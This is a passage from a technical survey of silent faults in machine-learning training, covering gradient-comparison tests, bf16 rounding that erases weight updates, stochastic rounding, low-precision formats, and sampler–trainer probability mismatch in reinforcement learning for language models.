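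When one framework loaded the saved weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it transposed a matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the weights were loaded correctly. But the loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's whole-run test, which checks that training is stable but doesn't check for a particular loss.

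Comparing one part of training with a reference first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems, while watching whole runs first revealed only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run tests, which is strong evidence that a stable run with a falling loss can still be training on the wrong objective.

These counts do not measure how often training goes wrong in general. Wen and colleagues deliberately tested new models, where faults are probably most common, and counted the same cause again if it appeared in another framework.

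### Faults that pass the tests

Comparing gradients at fixed weights can't detect faulty initialization. TTrace gives both programs the same initial weights, and Plumbline's single-step test loads the weights of a released model. Both tests would pass the code that gave SmolLM3's ranks a shared seed, because that code computes correct gradients. Detecting the fault requires checking the initial weights directly or comparing two runs that each draw their own weights, one with tensor parallelism and one without.

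A one-step test could also miss faults that appear later. In the small reproduction of the BLOOM fault, clipping first went wrong in the second iteration. Plumbline's single-step test also uses only a model's first layers, so it doesn't cover faults that appear only at full depth.

A test on a large group of weights can miss a large error in a few of them. If the query-normalization weights contribute a fraction $q$ of their group's squared gradient, an eightfold error gives $s=7\sqrt q$. With a noise floor of 5%, the limit is 0.2, so the test misses the error if $q$ is below about 0.08%. Testing small sets of copied weights separately would avoid this.

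Sometimes there is no independent reference. When Wen and colleagues ran their tests, Hugging Face's library had no version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline could not determine whether that model's layers were correct. When a framework runs the same published code as the reference, a bug in that code affects both equally, so comparing them does not reveal it.

Some researchers monitor the data-parallel ranks directly, which needs no reference. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, propose three measures, all taken before the ranks average their gradients: the spread of the losses across ranks, the spread of the gradient lengths, and the average similarity in direction between pairs of gradients,

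$$C=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert},$$

where $R$ is the number of ranks. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on eight processors, first with the same random seed on every rank, then with a different seed on one rank, and finally with a different seed on each. The spread of losses and gradient lengths grew as the seeds diverged.

Li and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability, but their evidence is weak. They present curves without repeated runs, and ranks that process different examples should have different gradients. Only the average of those gradients matters for the objective. Different seeds can still cause a problem with the data. Normally all ranks shuffle the data the same way and each takes its own eighth. If each rank shuffles differently, their shares overlap, and an epoch misses about $(7/8)^8$, or 34%, of the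 examples. Every example is still equally likely to appear over many random shuffles, so the objective stays the same.

These measures would also miss the query-normalization fault, which multiplies the same part of the gradient by 8 in every data-parallel copy of the model. The spread does not reveal the error without a correct gradient for comparison.

A test can't show whether a load-balancing loss is correct until the developer specifies which tokens the loss is computed over. A reference implementation that processes each document separately will give a different value from a framework that counts tokens over the whole batch, even if both work as intended.

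## How number formats discard or bias weight updates

The last operation of a training step can discard most of the gradient, even when every rank computes it correctly. The optimizer adds a small update to each stored weight, and the machine rounds the sum to the nearest number in the format. If the update is too small, the sum rounds back to the old weight. Comparing gradients does not detect this, because the rounding happens after the gradient reaches the optimizer.

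### When rounding erases an update

bf16 has 7 mantissa bits, so a weight between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ lies on a grid with spacing $2^{e-7}$. Rounding to nearest returns the old weight if the update is smaller than half that spacing. This limit is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. For example, a weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where consecutive bf16 numbers are $2^{-13}$ (about 0.00012) apart, so any change below about 0.000061 disappears.

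Adam's step is $\eta\,\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ if we ignore $\varepsilon$. When a weight's gradient is the same at every step, the ratio is 1 and the step equals the learning rate. When the gradient changes sign from batch to batch, it partly cancels in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$, and the step is smaller. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, uses an upper limit that follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

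$$\frac{|\hat m|}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\le\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}.$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$ the limit is 1.165, so no step can be much larger than the learning rate. With $\beta_2=0.999$ it is 7.3.

Fine-tuning often uses learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001. At 0.00001, a full-sized step is about a sixth of the smallest change that would move the weight of 0.02, and the lost steps do not accumulate. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the weight should be 0.03, but the stored value is still 0.02.

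### Master weights and loss scaling

The fp32 master copy described earlier solves this problem. Near 0.02, fp32 numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy records each step of 0.00001 almost exactly. In the example, the forward and backward passes use a bf16 value that stays the same for six steps and changes on the seventh, when the accumulated change passes 0.000061. The same delay affects reinforcement learning. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4–0.5% of the bf16 weights sent to the sampling engine changed per step.

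fp16 has three more mantissa bits than bf16, so its limit for the same weight is eight times smaller and a step of 0.00001 survives. (In one reinforcement-learning comparison, *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), 9.21% of fp16 weights changed in the first iteration, against 1.16% of bf16 weights.) However, fp16 has a narrow range and rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero. Gradients can be that small. Without a correction, a weight whose gradients all fall below this limit would never move, although Adam would normally give it steps of nearly ordinary size.

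Loss scaling, introduced earlier, corrects this by multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024, which brings most of the small gradients into fp16's range. The code then divides the gradients by the same constant in fp32. If the constant is too large, some gradients exceed fp16's largest value and become infinite. Training software usually skips such a step and lowers the constant. Since the skipped batches are the ones with the largest gradients, frequent skipping would slightly change which examples the model learns from. bf16 has the same range as fp32 and does not need loss scaling, which is one reason developers prefer it for language models, as Qiu and Yao (2025) note in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

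### Runs that lose most of their updates

Some training programs leave out the master copy to save memory. Wen and colleagues found one of their silent optimizer faults in such a program, where AdamW was updating bf16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

Singh studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In 9 of 12 open codebases, a default or documented recipe stored the trainable weights in bf16 without an fp32 master copy. Five of these nine train only small added matrices, at learning rates where full-sized steps survive rounding, while the other four train full weight matrices. In Singh's own runs of SmolVLA without the master copy, measured at every 100th step, rounding erased 79–99% of updates at a learning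 rate of 0.0001. Judging by the weights' sizes alone, the loss would be at least 12%, but the measured loss was far higher because most of Adam's steps are much smaller than the learning rate. With the master copy, at most 0.2% of weights stayed unchanged in a step.

Singh then measured how often the trained models completed a set of simulated tasks:

| Model | Learning rate | Success with bf16 storage | Success with fp32 copy |
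|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The loss curves barely showed the difference between the two formats. In the last row, the bf16 run ended with a training loss of 0.25 and the fp32 run with 0.19, yet the bf16 model nearly always failed and the fp32 model usually succeeded. The gaps at the default learning rates are less certain. When SmolVLA re-planned its movements every 10 actions instead of every 50, the gap at the default rate shrank from 10.2 points to 4.2. The runs at the lower learning rates were also too short for either version to finish learning.

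### What a run optimizes when only large updates survive

To a first approximation, a run without a master copy minimises the stated loss over fewer weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that in a 40-step check on a language model with half a billion parameters, at a learning rate of 0.000005, 93% of the weights did not change and no weight larger than 0.003 moved. If the large weights never move and the small ones move freely, the developer has in effect frozen most of the model without changing the objective.

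Rounding can change the objective for weights that move on only some steps. Suppose plain SGD trains a weight of 0.02. Nine batches in ten would lower it by 0.00001, and the tenth would raise it by 0.00009. The average change is zero, so the weight should stay near its current value. But rounding discards the nine small changes and enlarges the tenth to 0.00012, the gap between representable values near 0.02. The weight therefore increases, because only the rare batches with large gradients affect it. Adam averages gradients over several batches before the update is rounded, which should weaken this effect.

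A simpler explanation for the harm is that bf16 storage effectively lowers the learning rate. A smaller learning rate shrinks every update, so rounding erases more of them. If that is the main effect, a higher learning rate should repair the harm, but Singh did not test this. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, tuned the learning rate separately for each storage format.

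They fine-tuned the last $k$ blocks of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and asked how the best learning rate depends on $k$. For small steps, one step lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\,D_k\,\phi(\eta),$$

where $D_k$ is the reduction per unit of learning rate without rounding, and $\phi(\eta)$ is the share of it that survives rounding. $D_k$ is proportional to $k$, because each block contributes about equally. Chen and colleagues assume that the best rate gives about the same reduction per step for every $k$. With an fp32 master copy, $\phi=1$, so the best rate is proportional to $1/k$. With bf16 storage, they measured that $\phi$ grows in proportion to $\eta$ over the relevant range. The reduction is then proportional to $k\eta^2$, and the best rate to $1/\sqrt k$.

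Their searches roughly matched both rules. Keeping the gradients and Adam's running averages in fp32 did not change the bf16 rule, so the cause is the format in which the weights are stored. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model with 32 blocks, the rules gave a learning rate eight times higher for bf16 storage than for fp32. At these rates, both versions solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and they scored 57.3% and 57.9% on a stricter version.

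This suggests that much of the damage from lost updates comes from using a learning rate that is too low for bf16 storage. The evidence is not conclusive, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the sampling error on each score is nearly 4 points. The result also means that a learning rate copied from an fp32 run does not give the same training under bf16 storage, even with the same loss, data and optimizer.

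### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding preserves small updates on average without a master copy. If the exact result $x$ lies between neighbouring grid values $a$ and $b$, the machine rounds up to $b$ with probability $(x-a)/(b-a)$ and otherwise rounds down to $a$. The average result is exactly $x$. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.02 moves by 0.00012 on about 8% of steps and otherwise stays the same. After 1,000 steps it has moved by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.001.

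At any fixed weights, the average update under gradient descent is therefore the gradient of the stated loss times the learning rate, so the effective objective is unchanged. The noise still affects the path of training. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, describe this effect with a modified loss. Because gradient descent takes steps of finite length, it does not exactly follow the smooth downhill path on a loss $F$. It stays closer to the smooth path on a slightly different function, which with stochastic rounding is

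$$F_{\text{SR}}(x)=F(x)+\frac{\alpha}{4}\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\xi_\alpha(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is the list of weights and $\alpha$ is a constant learning rate. The second term penalises steep places. It comes from the finite steps, so it is present even in exact arithmetic. In the third term, $\xi_\alpha$ is the rounding error divided by $\alpha$, which expresses it as an error in the gradient. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the random choices in the rounding, so this term penalises places where rounding adds a lot of noise.

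When updates are smaller than the grid spacing, the formula simplifies. Since $\xi_\alpha$ averages to zero, the two penalties add up to $\frac{\alpha}{4}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F+\xi_\alpha\rVert^2$. Consider one weight with gradient $g$ and grid spacing $\Delta$. With probability $\alpha|g|/\Delta$ the weight jumps a full grid step, which corresponds to a gradient of size $\Delta/\alpha$. Otherwise it does not move. The mean square is then $\Delta|g|/\alpha$, and summing over all weights gives

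$$F_{\text{SR}}(x)=F(x)+\frac14\sum_i\Delta_i\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Ozkara and colleagues derive the same penalty in the limit of small learning rates. The penalty does not shrink as the learning rate falls, which fits their finding that training with stochastic rounding can stall at low learning rates. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of $F$ is also a minimum of $F_{\text{SR}}$.

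The proof covers gradient descent, not Adam. Ozkara and colleagues expect a similar result for Adam, but what they prove is an upper limit on its average squared gradient. The limit is higher for rounding to nearest than for stochastic rounding, and one of the extra terms grows as the learning rate falls. A higher upper limit does not prove that training is worse, so the stronger evidence comes from their pretraining runs, which used 20 to 49 billion tokens:

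| Parameters | Perplexity, stochastic rounding | Perplexity, mixed precision | Perplexity, plain bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 |
| 770M | 12.63 | 12.83 | 15.28 |
| 1.3B | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 |
| 2.7B | 10.22 | 10.31 | 11.67 |
| 6.7B | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 |

Plain bf16 with rounding to nearest was 13–19% worse than mixed precision at every size. Stochastic rounding was only slightly better than mixed precision, and the table has one figure per setting, so some of the differences may be noise. The comparison also depends on the learning rates. Ozkara and colleagues tuned the rate for each method, and stochastic rounding usually worked best at a higher one. Two earlier comparisons that used the same settings for both methods found stochastic rounding 2% worse in loss and 7% worse in perplexity.

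Compared with PyTorch's standard mixed precision, stochastic rounding used 11–30% less memory and ran up to 1.54 times as fast. It was only 3–6% faster than a leaner version of mixed precision.

With stochastic rounding, ranks that hold copies of the same weight must also draw the same random numbers when they round it. Otherwise the copies drift apart, as the layer norms did in BLOOM. Ozkara and colleagues found that runs without shared random numbers tended to diverge at high learning rates and ended with a worse loss at low ones. SmolLM3 had the opposite problem, because its ranks shared a seed when they needed different ones.

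### How biased rounding made attention fail

Rounding to nearest can also bias the gradient itself. Rounding errors usually cancel over many sums, but not when similar sums recur, as in the earlier example of adding 1 to 256. Qiu and Yao traced a well-known training failure to rounding errors biased in one direction.

For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2 models trained in bf16 with flash attention ran normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. Flash attention is a method that computes attention in blocks, so that it never has to store the full table of scores between tokens. Let $P$ be the attention weights, $V$ the values that they combine, and $O=PV$ the output. For each token $T$, the backward pass computes

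$$\delta_T=\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial O_{Tj}}\,O_{Tj}.$$

The failure develops as follows:

1. The bf16 additions in $PV$ leave rounding errors in $O$ that do not cancel.
2. These errors carry over to $\delta$, which comes out too high on balance.
3. The gradient of the query weights $W^Q$ depends on $\delta$. The correct gradient minus the bf16 gradient is
$$c\sum_T\big(\delta_T^{\text{bf16}}-\delta_T^{\text{fp32}}\big)\,(PK)_T^{\top}X_T,$$
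where $K$ contains the keys, $X$ the layer's inputs, and $c$ is a constant.
4. The matrices $(PK)_T^{\top}X_T$ are very similar across tokens and training steps. The errors in $\delta$ therefore push the weights in nearly the same direction at every step.
5. The query weights and the values computed from them grow until the loss explodes.

To find this chain, Qiu and Yao replayed the same batches in the same order and changed one part of the calculation at a time. Training still failed when they turned off the block-by-block computation. Using ordinary attention in only the second layer prevented the failure, as did computing only $O$ in fp32, even for just 6 of the 12 attention heads. These results are strong evidence about the cause in their model, but they studied only one small architecture in detail.

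The most direct fix is to compute $O$ in fp32. Another is to calculate $\delta$ from an equivalent formula that does not use the rounded output. Qiu and Yao instead make a small change to flash attention that reduces the rounding bias, so that the errors cancel again.

A single-step gradient test would probably miss this fault, which does harm by repeating an error in the same direction over many steps. Plumbline's limit, for example, rises with the difference between a bf16 and an fp32 reference, and this error consists entirely of that kind of difference.

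### Bias and noise in fp8 and 4-bit training

With fewer bits, rounding errors are larger and bias matters more. The usual 4-bit format has one mantissa bit and can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. NVIDIA's NVFP4 covers a wider range by giving each block of 16 numbers its own scale. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and restricts each scale to a power of two.

A typical recipe, such as the one in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026), rounds to nearest in the forward pass and rounds gradients stochastically. Rounding to nearest is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so using its true derivative would stop all learning. The code therefore treats the slope as 1. The resulting update is generally not the gradient of the loss, either with or without rounding.

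Stochastic rounding does not always remove bias from the gradients. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) describes formats that choose, for each block, whichever of two options fits the numbers better. This choice reintroduces bias, but mainly in the few largest gradient values, and the paper suggests that this is why removing the bias may not improve the training loss.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, made the most direct attempt to separate bias from noise. They trained small transformers on invented biographies and controlled how often each person appeared, from 1 to 256 times. They then measured how many more exposures a low-precision model needed to recall a fact as well as a bf16 model did:

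| Training setup | Exposures needed relative to bf16 |
|---|---|
| fp8 | 1.11 |
| NVFP4 | 1.32 |
| MXFP4 | 1.61 |
| NVFP4 in the forward pass only | 1.18 |
| NVFP4 in the backward pass only | 1.13 |
| bf16 with unbiased noise added to the backward pass | 1.11 |

The noise in the last row was the same size as NVFP4's rounding errors and had a similar pattern. Training with it took about as many extra exposures as training with real 4-bit rounding in the backward pass, so unbiased noise is enough to explain the extra exposures from that rounding. The fp8 figure is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

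Unbiased noise does harm because of Adam. If the noise adds $r$ times the gradient's own mean square, then $\sqrt{\hat v}$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r}$ and the average step shrinks by the same factor. The noise also makes up a larger part of each step. To separate these effects, Lu and Zhang doubled the noise and sent it to only one of Adam's two running averages. When it affected only $\hat v$, the model learned about as well as a bf16 model with a lower learning rate, and the harm faded during training. When it affected both averages, the model needed 1.33 times the exposures, and about two thirds of this increase (on a log scale) came from the noise in the steps themselves. A higher learning rate did not remove it. By contrast, when bf16 storage erases updates, retuning the learning rate seems to recover most of the performance.

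How much bias alone harms training is still unknown. Rounding in the forward pass biases the gradient, but it also adds noise, and the figure of 1.18 includes both effects. Adding unbiased noise to the forward pass does not separate them, because the loss is a curved function of the layers' outputs, so the noise also shifts the average gradient. Lu and Zhang's models had at most about 100 million parameters, and they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on a GPU instead of using hardware that supports it.

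### What a matching loss can hide

The evidence that well-designed low-precision training recipes work is convincing if the aim is a low average loss. Singh cites earlier work in which bf16 with a master copy matched fp32, and Lu and Zhang note that NVIDIA used NVFP4 to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with results close to an fp8 baseline. Researchers also tend to judge new methods by this standard. For example, *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) compares methods by their training-loss gap to bf16 and their scores on standard tasks.

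But an average over tokens gives little weight to anything rare. In Lu and Zhang's main experiment, NVFP4 raised the validation loss by only 0.5%. On the tokens that state a fact, it raised the loss by 0.67–0.85 for facts seen one to four times, and by at most 0.07 for facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase is 0.32 if every fact counts equally, but only 0.04 if facts are weighted by how often they appear, because half of these tokens belong to facts that appear 256 times.

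Lu and Zhang also compared models at equal validation loss, using earlier checkpoints of the bf16 runs. The NVFP4 models still needed about 1.2 times as many exposures as the bf16 models. Some of this gap came from 4-bit rounding during the test. When they tested both models with bf16 arithmetic, the ratio was 1.21 for biographies alone and 1.11 for biographies mixed into web text. The second result is compatible with no difference.

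Their version of NVIDIA's recipe closed 60% of the gap in validation loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures. Switching to bf16 for the last fifth of training did not help the model recall rare facts it had seen only before the switch. Even for facts it first saw after the switch, about half of the deficit remained.

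## Reinforcement learning when the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities

In pretraining, unbiased rounding differences mostly change the path of a run rather than its objective. In reinforcement learning they can change the average update, because one program generates the training text and another computes the gradients. If the two programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, the updates no longer follow the gradient of the expected reward. Researchers call this difference in probabilities the training-inference mismatch.

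### Why one model runs on two engines

The sampler, a program such as vLLM, writes responses one token at a time for a changing set of requests. The trainer, a program such as FSDP or Megatron, learns from those responses. It already has the full text, so it can run forward and backward passes over whole sequences. Each program is much faster with its own GPU code and its own way of dividing the work, so developers run both and regularly copy the trainer's new weights to the sampler.

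Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM and FSDP and found some tokens that one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. Most gaps are far smaller, but even a small gap can change which token is chosen. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. The sampler wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

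The sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities from the same weights partly because they use different code for the same operation. They also split long sums differently, and the result of a floating-point sum depends on how its terms are grouped. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin et al., 2026) identifies these splits as the main source of the mismatch. With expert parallelism, for example, a GPU usually adds up the outputs of its own experts in fp32 and then rounds the partial sum to bf16 before sending it. The number of ranks determines which experts share a GPU, and therefore which partial sums are rounded. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference in the router's scores can also send a token to a different expert, which changes the computations that follow.

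The gap between the two engines is small in absolute terms but large compared with the effect of one optimizer step. Comparing tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, Zhu and colleagues found that the median gap was 65–96% of the median change in a token's log-probability from one step.

### Policy gradient, advantage and importance weight

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y)R(y)$, where $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the response $y$, and $R(y)$ is the reward for it. Researchers call the distribution $p_\theta$ the model's policy. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

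$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The vector $\nabla\log p(y)$, called the score, points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The code samples responses, multiplies each response's score by its reward, and averages the products.

The score averages to zero when the text comes from $p$, because probabilities always add up to 1:

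$$\sum_v p_v\nabla\log p_v=\nabla\sum_v p_v=0.$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise, so developers replace the reward with the advantage $A$, introduced earlier.

If the responses come from another distribution $q$, each one needs an importance weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big].$$

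A response that $q$ produces twice as often as $p$ then counts half as much. The weight for a response is the product of the weights for its tokens, so small gaps compound. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a gap of about 0.02 per token in log-probability with an 8-bit sampler. Over long responses the gap added up to 8.9, which is a factor of about 7,300 in probability. Most code therefore weights each token separately. This corrects for the difference in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the difference in the probability of that earlier text.

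### The term that the mismatch adds

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive what happens without any correction. Fix the text so far, and let $q_v$ and $p_v$ be the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer give to the next token $v$. Write $s_v=\nabla\log p_v$ for the token's score and $A_v$ for the expected advantage after it, with bars for averages over the tokens that the sampler might pick. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

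$$\sum_v q_vA_vs_v=\bar A\,\bar s+\sum_v q_v\,(A_v-\bar A)(s_v-\bar s).$$

The last sum is the covariance, which carries the information about which tokens lead to higher rewards. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, depends on the rewards only through their mean. With matching engines it is zero. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues write it,

$$\bar s=\sum_v q_v\nabla\log p_v=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v},$$

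where the gradient treats $q$ as fixed. The KL divergence measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero when they are equal. The drift therefore pulls the trainer toward the sampler wherever the mean advantage is positive, and pushes it away wherever the mean advantage is negative.

A case with one parameter shows why this matters. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used earlier. Numerical differences in the sampler act like a small constant $b>0$ added to $z$, so the sampler picks the first token with probability $\sigma(z+b)$. Every answer earns a reward of 1, and the code doesn't subtract a baseline. The stated objective is then constant and has a gradient of zero, but the average update is

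$$\sigma(z+b)-\sigma(z)=\frac{d}{dz}\,\log\frac{1+e^{z+b}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

The function on the right is the effective objective, and it keeps rising as $z$ grows. Training therefore raises $z$ until the model almost always picks the first token, even though both tokens earn the same reward. If the sampler never received new weights, $z$ would rise by only $b$ and stop. It keeps rising because the weights are copied back after every step, which moves the sampler ahead again. With many parameters there is generally no effective objective, because $q$ changes with $\theta$ while the code differentiates only $p$.

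Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by adding a small fixed offset to the sampler's weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable when the sampler never received new weights, but these rewards gave the least stable runs when it received them after every step. Larger offsets also made runs collapse sooner, with one standard method failing at about step 160, 80 and 20 as the offset increased.

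Subtracting the group's average reward reduces the drift but does not remove it. The advantages add up to zero over all the attempts at a prompt, but the expected advantage at a given point in an attempt is positive if the attempt is on the way to a correct answer and negative if it already contains a mistake.

The mismatch also has a consistent sign. The sampler more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does, so on sampled tokens $\log p-\log q$ averages $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is never positive. This one-sided part accumulates over a response, while random differences partly cancel. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, it was only 7–10% of the average gap during normal training but had reached 51% by the time training began to collapse.

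### Training with matched engines

Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of this mismatch by building VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit. It uses the trainer's model code and GPU routines, and adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. The researchers compared VeXact with ordinary vLLM under REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch so that clipping could not mask the effect.

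The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. It was trained on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens and validated on AIME 2024, a high-school competition with 30 problems.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
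| VeXact, after continued improvement | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts showed the same contrast, so differences in routing can't be the whole cause.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with a different trainer, Megatron, and a different way of matching the engines. Their unmodified run on the 30-billion-parameter base model peaked near step 220, and its AIME accuracy then fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while the matched run kept improving. Two groups reached this result independently, which is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

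Not every mismatch makes training collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained the same base model with an 8-bit sampler and no correction, and it stayed stable for 800 steps, though on short texts. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* traces a collapse in two small models to TorchInductor, a compiler in vLLM that rewrites GPU code for speed. Turning it off prevented the collapse and slowed each step by less than 2%. The engines still differed without it, so the collapse in that setup depended on the particular differences that the compiler introduced.

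### Why both choices of old probability fail

Methods such as PPO and GRPO take several optimizer steps on each batch of responses. To limit how far the model moves, they multiply each token's advantage by the ratio

$$r=\frac{p_\theta(\text{token})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

and stop rewarding further movement once $r$ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The denominator is the token's probability before the first step. Developers can have the trainer recompute it or use the value that the sampler recorded.

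If the trainer recomputes the denominator of $r$, then $r$ equals 1 at the first step whatever probability the sampler assigned. The code treats the text as if the trainer had generated it, so the difference between sampler and trainer goes uncorrected. Later ratios correct only for changes in the trainer's policy since the batch began. Zhong and colleagues found that this distorted the update, with a larger shift for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

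Using the sampler's own value makes $r=p_\theta/q$, which is the correct importance weight for the token, but the mismatch then uses up part of the range that clipping allows. If $p/q$ is already 1.3 for a token with a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient before the model has changed. The gradient also still comes from the trainer's calculation, and an update that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler. Over the first ten steps of a small run, Zhong and colleagues found that the log-probability moved in the opposite direction to the advantage for 17.3% of tokens, and for none when the engines matched. The zero is surprising, because an update summed over many tokens can lower the probability of a token with a positive advantage even without a mismatch.

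In the main GRPO comparison on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched run held a training reward of about 0.93. When the run used recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. The reward declined to about 0.4 when the run used the sampler's probabilities. The matched engine was also more stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

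Ordinary monitoring can miss the early part of this failure. With recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of the KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, because the trainer had computed both policies' probabilities.

### Served weights that lag behind the optimizer

Even when the engines' arithmetic matches, the sampler may not have the optimizer's current weights. The sampler usually gets a bf16 copy of the optimizer's fp32 master weights, and only 0.4–0.5% of that copy changes per step.

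In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Andrew Gao and William Gao estimate that this rounding leaves the sampler 50–150 steps behind the optimizer. In their test on 64 logic puzzles, one optimizer step raised accuracy from 17% to 84% with an fp32 sampler, but with a bf16 sampler accuracy was still 19% after three steps. The jump to 84% probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than better reasoning.

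The usual check compares the trainer's probability for a token with the sampler's. It can't detect this lag because the trainer also rounds its weights to bf16 for the forward pass, so both probabilities come from the same rounded weights and their ratio stays near 1. Gao and Gao also compared the master copy's probabilities with the served copy's, which training frameworks do not do. The average difference in log-probability per token between the two copies grew to 0.10–0.16 on mathematics problems and about 0.45 on logic puzzles, while the difference measured by the usual check stayed at about 0.01.

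The code computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the master weights. Small changes that never reach the sampler accumulate in the master copy without affecting the reward. On HumanEval+, a programming test, one run's rounded copy scored 59.8% after about 100 steps, while its master copy scored 9.1%. Of the nine runs with scores for both copies, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage, and two had one at the end. A developer who saves the master copy in fp16 can therefore release a model that was never evaluated during training.

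Their remedy uses stochastic rounding instead of rounding to nearest when sending the weights to the sampler, and computes gradients on that same rounded copy. Both parts are necessary. When gradients were computed on the master copy instead, the random rounding created a new mismatch, and several runs collapsed.

Across 25 pairs of runs, the remedy finished more than one point ahead in 18, within a point in six, and behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

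| Task | Parameters | Rounding to nearest | Unbiased rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 1.7B | 33% | 57% |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 0.6B | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6B | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| Nim (a game) | 1.7B | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| MATH, levels 3–5 | 1.7B | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| List functions | 1.7B | 66.8% | 52.3% |

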